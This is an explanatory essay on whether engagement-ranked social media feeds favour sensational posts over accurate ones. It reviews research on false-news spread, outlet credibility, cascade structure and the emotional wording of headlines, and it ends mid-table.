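# Why social media feeds favour sensational posts, whether or not they have been fact-checked

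## How ranked feeds work and what the claim says

Social media feeds are the scrolling lists of posts that people see when they open services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). On most large services, a computer program orders the posts, mainly by estimating how likely each user is to react to each one. Critics argue that this method favours sensational posts, which stir strong emotion or curiosity, whether they are true, false or unchecked. But Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, list as a common misperception the idea that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content.

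### Chronological and ranked feeds

Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) describes Facebook's Feed as a constantly updating list of status updates, photos, videos and links in the middle of the user's home page. The order of such a list matters because hardly anyone reads to the end. If the accounts a user follows publish 600 posts a day and the user looks at only 80, the ranking rule in effect determines which 80 the user sees.

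A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) defines a ranked feed as one that orders posts by predicted engagement instead of time. For each user, the program estimates the chance of various reactions to each available post, combines the estimates into a score using weights that the company sets, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Two people who follow the same accounts can therefore see quite different feeds.

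Most large platforms rank posts primarily by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a daylong workshop attended by academics and staff from seven large platforms. Instagram and Twitter switched to this kind of ranking in 2016 and Reddit in 2021.

A ranked feed can also include posts from strangers, whereas a chronological feed ordinarily contains only posts from accounts that the user follows. In the United States, 36.6% of the views in Facebook's Feed between April and June 2026 were of recommended posts from sources to which the user had no connection. Turning ranking off would therefore change which posts can appear as well as their order. In practice, the distinction is less sharp, because the "chronological" feeds that platforms have tested usually keep some quality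 filters, and the ranked ones include many rules unrelated to engagement.

### Engagement and reach

Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item. They count likes, comments, reposts and clicks, along with continuous measures such as the time a user spends looking. Some of these actions are hardly deliberate, such as slowing down to stare at a photo of a car crash. Engagement also does not imply approval, because replying "this is a lie" and reposting a claim to mock it both count.

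Reach is the number of times a platform shows a post. Companies also call it impressions, views or exposure, and sometimes use "reach" to mean the number of people who saw the post. Meta counts a "content view" whenever a post appears in Feed, and separately estimates "content viewers", the accounts that saw it. Someone who scrolls past the same post five times adds five views and one viewer. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) noted that Facebook's public top-20 lists counted only viewers, so a website someone saw once in three months counted as much as one they saw constantly.

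A post can have high reach and little engagement, or the reverse. Suppose a platform shows a recipe 100,000 times and it gets 200 likes, then shows an insult aimed at a politician 2,000 times and it gets 400 replies. The recipe has fifty times the reach, but the insult has twice the engagement and a hundred times as much per showing.

In 2021 Facebook relied on the difference between engagement and reach. CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned, regularly showed conservative commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino among the accounts with the most engagement. Facebook responded with a list of what the most people had seen. Engadget noted that none of those commentators appeared on it, and that the top websites included YouTube, Amazon and the fundraising site GoFundMe. In *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), Facebook argued that engagement does not equate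 to reach. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was correct, and the two lists don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

Users must see a post before they can react to it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) therefore models Twitter in separate stages, including one for what each user sees as a result of the platform's recommendations and another for whether the user then interacts with it. In a ranked feed, early reactions also raise a post's predicted score, so the platform shows it more often and it gets more reactions. This means we can't tell from a repost count alone whether a post spread because people were keen on it or because the platform showed it to more of them.

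### What makes a post sensational

Sensational content is material that its author has chosen or worded to arouse strong emotion or curiosity. Khawar and Boukes (2025), in *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)*, trace it to the cheap "penny press" newspapers of the nineteenth century. They distinguish a sensational topic, such as crime or disaster, from a sensational form, meaning the wording and pictures. For tweets by news outlets, they divided form into ten features that a person or program can check for, including exaggeration, words in capitals, rows of exclamation marks, questions, numbered lists, slang, and photos or video. They made their own list because neither academics nor the industry agree on what counts as sensationalism online. The list makes sensationalism measurable, but it is broad enough that a sober tweet about interest rates has one of the features if it includes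 a photo.

The definition of sensational content does not mention accuracy. Content is false if its factual claims are wrong, whatever its tone. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) had 203 adults rate mock posts that varied separately in style and accuracy, so both the clickbait and plain styles came in true and false versions.

Source credibility is a rating of an outlet's general reliability. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, scores each one on nine yes-or-no criteria. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses these ratings to study misinformation, reports that an outlet earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content, and that the smallest award is 5 points, for naming the people who create its content. Researchers like such scores because one rating covers thousands of posts that link to the same site, when checking each post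 would be impractical. But the rating describes the outlet's habits and is little help in judging any single post. A careful newspaper sometimes runs a misleading headline, and a disreputable site can publish an accurate story. In an Australian study, 55 adults recorded online content that they found false, misleading or untrustworthy, and AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) reports that mainstream outlets with clickbait-style headlines were among the sources they named most often. These were the participants' own judgements, not a fact-checker's, but they illustrate how much a reader's view of a post can differ from the outlet's standing.

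Outlet ratings are also limited because many posts don't come from an outlet. Between April and June 2026, 98.9% of the Facebook Feed views that Meta counted in the United States were of posts without a link to an outside site.

A clickbait headline hints at a story but leaves out a key part, so that the reader must follow the link to find out. "This is why..." is a typical opening. A post that tells the whole shocking story at once is sensational but isn't clickbait in this strict sense. Respectable outlets use clickbait features too. According to an article from UC Davis on the study by Khawar and Boukes, 36.3% of the tweets from the *Los Angeles Times* and *USA Today* had at least one of the ten features, compared with 51.8% of those from BuzzFeed and the Huffington Post.

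### Four posts about one event

Suppose that a water company has found too much lead in the taps of a primary school. Pupils drank from those taps for eleven days before anyone warned their parents, and no child has fallen ill. Four people post about it.

| | Sensational | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Children drank LEAD at this school for eleven days. Nobody told their parents." | "The water company has published its spring test results. Lead exceeded the limit at one of 14 schools." |
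| **False** | "Three children DEAD from school tap water. Share before they delete this!!" | "The spring test results put lead at all 14 schools within the legal limit." |

If the critics are right, a feed that ranks by predicted reactions will lift both sensational posts and bury both dull ones, whether or not they are true. The sensational true post does a public service by warning parents quickly. The dull false post may be the most dangerous of the four, because a parent who believes it will let a child go on drinking the water, but few people would see it. Any of the four could come from a newspaper with a high credibility rating or from an anonymous account. A clickbait version ("What this school found in its taps will horrify you") would contain almost nothing that could be true or false.

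Whether a post is true is separate from whether anyone has checked it. A fact-checked post is one whose claim a fact-checker has examined, and the verdict may be true, false or mixed. The term therefore doesn't imply that a post was confirmed or debunked, though people often read it as one or the other. Leaving mixed verdicts aside, a post has been checked and found true, checked and found false, or not checked.

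Most posts are unexamined. Meta says its system selects from trillions of posts, while a person must research and write up each check. Many posts also make no claim that a checker could settle. The Finnish think tank Sitra simulated young users in Finland, France and Romania. According to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 67% of the political posts these users were shown offered opinion as entertainment, in forms like memes and AI-made videos that give a fact-checker little to test. A post's status can also change. The invented post about three dead children starts out unexamined, and by the time a checker finds it false, most of the people who will ever see it may already have done so.

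### The attention economy

Feeds rank posts by reactions largely for commercial reasons, usually described as the attention economy. The idea goes back to 1971, when the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. Services that are free to use earn money by selling some of that attention to advertisers, so they gain from each extra minute a user stays. They cannot tell directly whether the user found that minute worthwhile, and surveys reach only a small fraction of users and posts. Reactions are easy to collect in enormous numbers, so services use them to measure attention. Ranking by reactions does hold people's attention. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users can shape for themselves, cites experiments from 2020 in which semi-chronological feeds cut the time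 people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. Pisani and colleagues therefore assume that any loss of engagement makes a platform less likely to adopt a reform.

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) simulates two feeds that show how holding a user's attention differs from serving the user. The first orders posts by the user's interest to maximise engagement. The second also starts with the most interesting posts, but when the next one would no longer be worth the user's time, it shows something dull enough to make the user leave. A company that depends on advertising has little reason to build the second kind.

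### The argument in five premises

The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, a short briefing from Harvard, compresses the critics' case into a line: algorithms boost information that creates strong emotions, especially anger, because it brings more clicks and so more profit. That line runs together several claims, some of which could be false while others hold. Set out separately, they are these:

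1. Sensational posts draw more reactions than plain ones, whether they are true or false.
2. Ranking gives more reach to posts with higher predicted reactions, and gives accuracy little or no weight.
3. Ranked feeds therefore show more sensational material than unranked feeds would.
4. Fact-checks come too late, or cover too few posts, to offset this.
5. People who post learn what earns reach, and they make more of it.

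The critics conclude that platform design is a major cause of how much sensational material people see.

The claim that sensational posts draw more reactions is about people, and it could be true even if no platform ranked posts. Platform executives have accepted it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in a November 2018 note that, when left unchecked, "people will engage disproportionately with more sensationalist and provocative content". The note appears in emails released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). He added that tabloids had relied on the same habit for more than a century. Both sides can cite that remark, because it supports the claim about people but makes it harder to blame Facebook for the habit.

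On ranking, the contestable part of the claim is "little or no weight". *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that platform algorithms tend to rank on likes, shares, comments or watch time rather than on indicators of accuracy or credibility. But Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms also give substantial weight to "quality" scores, which are the same for every viewer and cover things like spam, toxicity or informativeness. A spam score doesn't measure accuracy, so whether the premise holds depends on which of these scores a platform uses and how much weight they get relative to predicted reactions.

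Ranked feeds do not necessarily show more sensational material, even if sensational posts draw more reactions and ranking favours reactions. Quality rules might push the same posts back down, or users might follow so many sensational accounts that a newest-first feed is just as sensational. Any test needs a baseline for comparison, and researchers disagree about which one is fair.

The premise about fact-checks answers an obvious defence of the platforms, that checkers will catch the errors. How many they catch depends on how quickly they work and how many posts they cover. But even a checker who reviewed every post immediately would have no reason to hold back the sensational true post about lead. Fact-checks can therefore at best offset the sensational material that is false.

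If posters learn what spreads, ranking would influence what they write as well as what users see. Clementson argues that people who post do learn this from ranking systems, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Zuckerberg called the pull towards provocative posts "a basic incentive problem", and his remedy was to give a post less distribution the closer it came to the limit of what Facebook's rules allowed. If posters do adapt, users who have switched to a chronological feed will also see the effects, because they read posts from the same people.

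Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion needs further support, because "major" is a claim about size. The rival explanation is that users would seek out and share much the same material under any ordering, because they want it. Critics do not have to show that feeds favour falsehood. A ranking program with no measure of truth treats a true post and a false one alike if it predicts the same reactions to both. It could still spread more falsehood than truth if false posts tend to be more sensational, and a sensational story is easier to write when it doesn't have to be true.

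## Whether false and unreliable posts spread further

The critics' argument is about sensational posts, but most of the studies cited for it examine false posts or posts that link to unreliable outlets. This is because researchers can use fact-checkers' verdicts and outlets' ratings, but have no ready-made label for sensationalism. Their estimates of how false or unreliable posts perform range from several times better than other posts to somewhat worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted and which posts they compared.

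### True and false rumours on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied the rumours on Twitter that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had examined. Their data cover about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of reposts, each starting from one original post) from 2006 to 2017, tweeted more than 4.5 million times by about three million people. Engber (2022) reported in *The Atlantic* that by March 2022 about 5,000 academic papers had cited the study and more than 500 news outlets had mentioned it. His article, *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*, corrects something he had shared about the study.

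The researchers collected the verdicts of six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and searched Twitter's archive for English-language replies that linked to one of these sites. If a reply linked to a Snopes article about the claim in the original tweet, they gave that tweet Snopes's verdict. A program compared the tweet with the article's headline, and people inspected the doubtful matches. The team then looked for other tweets with the same text, link or picture, and collected every repost. When two websites had checked the same claim, the websites agreed at least 95% of the time and never gave directly opposite verdicts.

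Vosoughi and his co-authors treated any assertion on Twitter as news, whoever made it. They rejected colleagues' suggestion to take true news from "reliable sources" because Americans disagree about which sources are reliable.

The researchers measured each cascade in four ways. Its size is the number of users in it, its depth is the number of reposts in its longest chain, and its breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. Structural virality is the average distance between pairs of users in the cascade. With four users, it is 1.5 if three people repost directly from the first, and 1.67 if each reposts from the one before. Twitter's data credit every repost to the original author, so the researchers reconstructed the chains from repost times and who followed whom.

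| | False | True | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 1,699 | 490 | 259 |
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 | 19,287 |
| Cascades with at least one repost | 39% | 25% | 21% |
| Average users per cascade | 43 | 8 | 16 |
| Largest cascade (users) | 46,895 | 1,649 | 23,228 |
| Greatest depth | 24 | 12 | 19 |

False rumours scored higher on all four measures of spread, in every subject from politics to natural disasters. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten reshares. False political news spread furthest, reaching 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false news reached 10,000.

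The "people" in these figures are users who reposted the rumour. The study did not count views, so it measures engagement, not reach. The comparison at 1,500 people also rests on very few true rumours, since the largest true cascade had only 1,649 users. About 61% of the false cascades and 75% of the true ones were a single tweet that nobody reposted, so the large differences come from a small number of widely reposted falsehoods.

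The most quoted number is that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be reposted. The people who spread false rumours had fewer followers, were less active and had joined Twitter more recently, so the difference can't be explained by better-connected people spreading them. To account for such differences, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 3.7 million occasions on which someone could have reposted a rumour. It predicted reposting from whether the rumour was false and from five facts about the account that first posted it, such as its age and its number of followers. The odds of a repost were 1.71 times as high for a false rumour as for a true or mixed one, but that doesn't mean the probability was 71% higher. If a true post had a 10% chance of a repost, a false one would have about a 16% chance, which is about 60% higher. In the same model, a post from an account that Twitter had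 verified had 4.16 times the odds, so whether the account was verified mattered more than whether the rumour was false.

The study is poor evidence against ranking algorithms, although people often cite it for that purpose. Its cascades date from October 2008 to December 2016, and Twitter switched to a ranked timeline only in 2016, so most of these rumours spread through a chronological feed. The number of false rumours did peak again at the end of 2016, around the US presidential election, so some of the data come from a ranked feed, but ranking is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The study is much better evidence about what people choose to repost.

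### Novelty, emotion and bots

Vosoughi and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. The first was that false rumours are more novel. They sampled 4,769 users who had reposted a rumour and about 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days beforehand. A program scored each tweet on 200 topics, and the researchers measured how much the rumour's scores differed from those of the earlier tweets. False rumours differed more than true ones on all three measures of distance. Everyone in the sample had reposted a rumour, so the test can't show how much novelty influenced the decision to repost. The researchers did not claim that novelty causes reposts.

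They also examined the emotions in people's replies, using a dictionary that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions. Replies to false rumours contained more words of surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words of sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The difference was largest for surprise, at 0.205 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.102 for disgust and at most 0.061 for the emotions more common in replies to true ones. This fits the novelty explanation, but it doesn't show how the rumours themselves were worded, since a calm tweet can provoke a horrified reply.

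Lastly, the researchers tested whether bots, accounts run by programs, explained the difference in how true and false posts spread. A detection program classified 13.2% of the accounts as bots, and the main analysis left them out. When the researchers put the bots back, true and false cascades grew by about the same proportion, so they concluded that humans were responsible for the difference.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. As a further check, the researchers made the detector stricter, until it classified 54% of accounts as bots. False cascades were still larger than true ones, but the difference in size fell from 0.134 to 0.021 on the same 0-to-1 scale. A setting that strict must have removed many real people, so the check doesn't prove that bots caused the gap. It does suggest that much of the gap depended on accounts that behave a little like bots, some of which may simply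 be people who tweet a lot.

### The claims that fact-checkers choose

A true claim gets fact-checked when someone doubts it or when it matters in a dispute. Nobody checks a tweet such as "The water company has published its spring test results." The study therefore compares false rumours with true claims that people argue about. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) object in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* that these checked claims are a highly selective sample and do not represent true claims in general.

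The sample biases the comparison between true and false claims, but it is hard to say in which direction. It leaves out routine truths that hardly anyone reposts, and including them would make true claims appear to spread even more slowly. But it also leaves out widely reposted news that nobody disputes, such as an election result or the death of a famous person, and including that would have the opposite effect. The false claims are selective too, because fact-checkers are unlikely to check a falsehood that nobody notices.

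Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and collected a second sample of rumours that none of the six organisations had checked. A program searched about three million English tweets from June to December 2016 for spreading rumours, and three students, unaware of one another, researched the results. Removing false alarms and claims that the six organisations had already covered left 169 rumours, which spread in 13,240 cascades. The three students agreed on 90% of the verdicts. False rumours again spread further, and the largest false cascade had 1,565 users, compared with 128 for the largest true one.

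This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that the fact-checkers' choice of stories produced the result. The program looked for rumours, so it would still miss ordinary, undisputed news. The researchers conceded that even this sample may leave out stories that never spread.

Other comparisons of checked claims have given mixed results. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, by Friggeri and others, found little difference in depth between true and false rumours, and more shares per rumour for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues mention it in a note and give it less weight because it was smaller and ended before false news became common. A Chilean study, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), had results closer to theirs. It covered claims about the country's mass protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that false content on Twitter took two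 hours to reach a size that true content took six hours to reach, with imprecise content in between. The sizes of false and true reply chains also differed by more than chance would easily explain (p of about 0.01). These posts were also ones that someone had thought worth checking, so the same objection applies to this study.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

The other main objection is that the 2018 study's famous claim, that falsehood travels "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than the truth, may not describe four separate findings. A cascade of 10,000 people will almost always be deeper and broader than a cascade of ten, so if false cascades are simply larger, they will be deeper and broader as well.

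Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested this with the same Twitter data. When they compared the shapes of true and false cascades sampled to have the same sizes, the differences almost disappeared. If a true story and a false one each reached 100 people, their patterns of reposts would look nearly the same.

The method does not automatically remove differences. When they applied it to another study, which had compared videos, pictures, news and petitions on Twitter, the differences in shape remained. Petitions do seem to spread differently from pictures.

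In the lecture slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains why false and true cascades might look the same. He simulated 30,000 cascades at each of two levels of infectiousness, the average number of people each sharer passes a story to. Higher infectiousness produced more large cascades, but among cascades of one particular size, each shape was as likely at one level as at the other. To reach four people, including the first, a story must always be passed on three times, and infectiousness changes how often that happens but not who passes the story to whom. Real true and false cascades show the same pattern, which suggests that both spread by the same process and that false stories are just more infectious.

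Their result therefore contradicts the idea that false news spreads in its own way, for instance through unusually long chains of strangers. It also weakens the case for some proposed remedies. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander said that warning people about stories with long chains, or restraining accounts with many followers, would slow true and false news equally.

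Juul's analysis doesn't undo the finding that false cascades were larger, which is what matters for the argument about feeds. Juul said the patterns arise because fake news "spreads person to person at a higher rate". A small difference in that rate can have a large effect on a cascade's size. In the simplest model, where each sharer brings in R further sharers on average and R is below 1, the expected size is 1/(1 − R). Raising R by an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.9, doubles the average cascade from five people to ten.

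Because Juul and Ugander reused the original cascades, they also inherited the fact-checkers' choice of claims. Matching cascades by size cannot correct for that.

### Unreliable outlets on seven platforms

Mosleh and colleagues avoided relying on fact-checkers' choice of which posts to check by using ratings of outlets and taking every post that linked to a rated one. They collected 10,966,502 posts, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They measured quality with ratings of 11,520 websites on a scale from 0 to 1, which other researchers had made by combining the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. The BBC and Reuters are among the most frequently shared sites at the top of the scale, Fox News and the *Daily Mail* in the middle, and Infowars at the bottom.

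People who link to Infowars differ from people who link to Reuters in many ways, such as how many followers they have and how well they write. The researchers therefore compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user. If a woman posts ten links to Reuters and ten to Infowars in a month, they compare how many likes and reposts each set drew from her followers. Someone who links to only one kind of outlet contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

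On all seven platforms, users got more engagement for their links to lower-quality sources, but the effect was small. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites drew roughly 7% more engagement than the same user's posts linking to the highest-quality ones. This figure is not comparable with the 70% from the Twitter rumours, which was the difference in odds of a repost between individual claims. Mosleh and his co-authors counted likes and reposts together and judged the outlet rather than the claim. The 7% is a better guide to how much more engagement a typical unreliable news link gets, because it covers all the news links that people posted, not only the disputed claims.

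High-quality outlets still collected far more engagement in total, because people linked to them far more often. If users post ten links to reliable sites for every link to an unreliable one, and each reliable link draws 100 reactions while the unreliable link draws 107, the reliable sites get 1,000 reactions in total and the unreliable site gets 107. Unreliable links therefore do better individually, even though most of what people engage with is reliable news.

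It isn't clear that unreliable outlets do especially well. When the researchers broke the result down by website, much of it came from a few well-known newspapers and news agencies doing badly, including *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters. Paywalls did not explain this. The breakdown gives little support to the idea that outrageous stories from fringe sites outperform everything else, though a critic of feeds might take it as a sign that sober posts fail to draw reactions.

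X was the only platform where Mosleh and colleagues could see how many views each post got. Users' links to low-quality sites got more views, but the association between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as that between quality and engagement, so the extra reactions mostly didn't bring extra views. The researchers suggest that X may have limited the reach of such posts because some groups of users never engage with them, or that the people who repost them have few followers. Studies that count only reactions therefore probably exaggerate how many more views unreliable news gets. The engagement gap also appeared on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so users' own preferences may explain part of it.

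The data are limited to one month and seven platforms. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, which are among the largest services, are missing because they didn't provide data on individual users' posts.

### News accounts before the European elections

*An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage*, by the non-profit fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, covers three of those missing services in the months before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Science Feedback picked news outlets from Germany, France, Poland, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden with very high or very low credibility ratings, leaving out those in between to avoid arguments about borderline cases. This gave 195 accounts across Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, including those of *El País* and *Die Zeit* in the high-credibility group and InfoVojna and FranceSoir in the low-credibility group. The organisation then collected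 everything these accounts posted from 1 January to 14 June.

Science Feedback divided each post's popularity by the account's number of followers, because outsiders rarely get the data for the more obvious test, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one. If a platform favours credible sources, a credible news account's posts should do better than those of a less credible account with the same number of followers. On all three services, credible accounts' posts did worse. The table gives the averages per post for every 1,000 followers.

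| Platform | What was counted | Low-credibility accounts | High-credibility accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Interactions | 18.77 | 8.35 | 2.25 |
| Facebook | Interactions | 1.03 | 0.32 | 3.22 |
| YouTube | Views | 200.71 | 141.05 | 1.42 |

For posts about the European Union or the elections, the ratio rose to 7.5 on Facebook and 2.3 on YouTube, and fell to 1.69 on Instagram.

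These ratios are far larger than the 7% that Mosleh and his co-authors found, but the comparison behind them is much weaker. The high-credibility accounts mostly belong to national newspapers and public broadcasters, which have very large followings, and large accounts commonly get fewer reactions per follower. Many people follow a national newspaper out of habit and never look at it again, while the followers of a small conspiracy site are more likely to be enthusiasts. An account with a million followers and 10,000 reactions per post would score 10 reactions per thousand followers, and one with 10,000 followers and 300 reactions would score 30, although the first drew about 33 times as many reactions.

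The credible accounts also posted more often. On Facebook they averaged about 29 posts a day each, compared with 13 for the others, so each of their posts had more competition from the same account. Science Feedback acknowledges that size could explain the result and that its sample was too small to test this properly. It also suggests that the audiences of low-credibility accounts may spend more time on the platform or react more freely. Mosleh and his co-authors removed differences of this kind by comparing posts by the same user, and they found a far smaller gap.

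Science Feedback suspects that platforms give reactions much more weight than credibility, noting that at least 35 of the 39 signals Facebook disclosed for one of its recommendation systems measure engagement or views. The suspicion is reasonable, but the audit can't confirm it, because a chronological feed might have produced the same ratios if low-credibility accounts simply have keener followers. The audit does show that in 2024 none of the three platforms favoured credible accounts strongly enough for an outsider to detect it.

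YouTube is the only service where the audit counted views, and it had the smallest gap. This may be a coincidence, since the accounts differed between services, but it resembles the result on X, where quality made less difference to views than to engagement.

### Higher-rated sources and views on X

*Friends as Sensors*, a paper from October 2026, found the opposite relationship between quality and reach. It used NewsGuard's ratings of outlets to compare 9,741 randomly chosen X users with 9,121 accounts that those users had reposted. The reposted accounts were therefore much better connected, averaging 56.7 million views each in the data, compared with 325,000 for the random users.

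In both groups, original tweets with links to higher-rated outlets tended to get more views. The correlation was 0.24 among the well-connected accounts and 0.21 among the random users, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations account for only about 5% of the variation in views between tweets, but they are evidence against the idea that unreliable news gets the most reach.

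The correlation in *Friends as Sensors* does not contradict the results of Mosleh and colleagues, because the two studies compare different things. For example, a journalist with half a million followers might link only to highly rated newspapers and get 50,000 views each time, while an ordinary user gets 100 views for a link to a newspaper and 107 for a link to an unreliable site. Links to reliable outlets then get far more views on average, even though the only person who posts both kinds gets slightly more with the unreliable one. The correlation mixes the effect of an outlet's quality with the effect of who links to it. It is the right measure of which sources get seen, but comparing each user's own posts is a better way to tell whether linking to unreliable sites gets a user more views.

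The relationship between rating and reach can also change quickly. Right-leaning outlets had much lower ratings on average than left-leaning ones, and between June and October 2024, during the US election campaign, views per tweet for links to right-leaning outlets rose about 2.5-fold among the well-connected accounts. Views for left-leaning outlets stayed flat, as did views for right-leaning ones among random users. The data can't show whether X's algorithm caused the rise or people turned to prominent right-wing accounts. There is also no sign that the news itself became more sensational, so politics and platform policy can change how many people see low-rated outlets without any change in the outlets' style.

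Reliability seems to make no difference to how early a link spreads. When well-connected accounts and random users shared the same news link, it appeared among the well-connected accounts a median of 70 minutes earlier, and this lead was about the same for reliable and unreliable outlets.

### Accuracy, reliability and sensationalism

These studies all sort posts by truth or by source, not by how sensational they are, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether sensational posts do better "regardless of accuracy".

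*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* comes closest to measuring sensationalism, by comparing the emotional language of true and false rumours on Twitter. False rumours had more negative language and a higher share of words that express disgust, fear and surprise. Their cascades also lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 for true rumours. Emotional wording is one ingredient of a sensational post, but a word count would miss others, such as a misleading picture or a clickbait headline. The rumours had also been fact-checked, so the sample is no more representative than the earlier ones.

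If false posts are more often sensational, they could spread further than true ones even if nobody's decision to share depended on accuracy. Suppose that every sensational post gets 20 reposts and every dull one gets 10, whether true or false. If 60% of false posts are sensational but only 20% of true ones are, false posts will average 16 reposts and true posts 12. A researcher who records only whether each post is true or false will find that false posts get a third more reposts, but the whole difference comes from the larger share of false posts that are sensational.

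Falsehood might also help a post spread, apart from how sensational the post is. An invented story can be more novel than real events, and a partisan may like a false claim because it says what no accurate source would. The Twitter data would look much the same whether or not falsehood had this separate effect. Vosoughi and colleagues criticised earlier research for comparing scientific stories with conspiracy theories, because the two differ in style as well as truth, and style affects how far a story spreads. Their own comparison of true and false rumours has the same problem, because it controlled for who posted a rumour but not for how sensationally it was written.

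"Regardless of accuracy" may mean only that ranking programs ignore accuracy, which could be true however far true and false posts spread. If it means that true and false posts spread equally well, it is wrong on average for the rumours that fact-checkers examined on Twitter. It might still be right for true and false posts that are equally sensational. To find out, researchers would have to vary a post's style while keeping its accuracy the same.

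## Why sensational posts draw more reactions

The critics' first premise is that sensational posts draw more reactions than plain ones, whether they are true or false. Researchers suggest that people notice what is negative or new, like to express moral feelings and outrage, and think little about accuracy when they share. The best tests compare different wordings of the same story, because this keeps its accuracy the same.

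### Negative words in headlines

Upworthy, an American website that did much to popularise clickbait, ran thousands of headline tests on its own readers. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, and each visitor saw one at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments from January 2013 to April 2015. The experiments covered 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. The researchers used a dictionary to count positive words such as "love" and negative ones such as "awful", and compared the headlines within each experiment.

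In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would bring about 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 showings. Still, readers preferred negative wording even though the site advertised itself as a source of positive news.

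Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. Negative words again attracted more clicks, while positive words made no reliable difference. Words such as "I" and "my" had a larger positive effect than negative words. A model that used eleven features of the wording picked the more successful headline only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative wording therefore attracts clicks but is only a small part of what makes a headline successful.

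Robertson and colleagues also found that words of sadness slightly raised the odds of a click, while words of joy and fear lowered them and words of anger had no clear effect. These results don't fit the usual picture of sensational news. The researchers suggest that this is because clicks are private, while friends can see what a person shares and learn something about them from it. Fear and anger may therefore matter more for reposts than for clicks.

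Evidence is mixed on whether negative posts get more reposts. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* examined tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, and about same-sex marriage, which people discussed in mostly positive terms. On both topics, tweets that were more negative got more reposts. But in tweets about COVID-19 research papers, each positive word was associated with 7.5% more reposts and negative words made no difference, according to *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*. People who share research papers may want to pass on good news about vaccines and treatments.

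The Upworthy tests show that negative wording can increase clicks even when the facts of the story stay the same. The archive has no fact-check verdicts on the stories, so the tests don't show whether negative wording helps false stories as much as true ones.

### Novelty

The evidence on novelty is weaker, because none of it comes from an experiment that varied how novel a post was. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours were more novel than true ones, but only among people who had already reposted a rumour. Headlines in the Upworthy archive drew fewer clicks over the years, and on a common scale this decline was about twenty times as large as the effect of negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new to readers.

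Other things also changed between 2013 and 2015, including Upworthy's audience and the number of sites copying its style, so the decline may have other causes. It also concerns the novelty of a style, while Vosoughi and colleagues measured the novelty of a rumour's content. If styles do wear out, a trick that draws reactions this year may draw few in three years, for true and false posts alike. But a person who invents a story can still make its content as surprising as they like.

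### Moral and emotional words

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 tweets about three divisive subjects in American politics. They counted words from a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones, and called words in both, such as "hate", moral-emotional. They estimated how the number of reposts changed with each extra word of each kind, allowing for factors such as how many followers the author had and whether the tweet included a link or picture.

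Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more reposts. Words that were only moral or only emotional had smaller and less consistent effects. The table gives the estimated change in reposts per additional moral-emotional word, for all such words and for positive and negative ones separately.

| Subject | Tweets | All | Positive | Negative |
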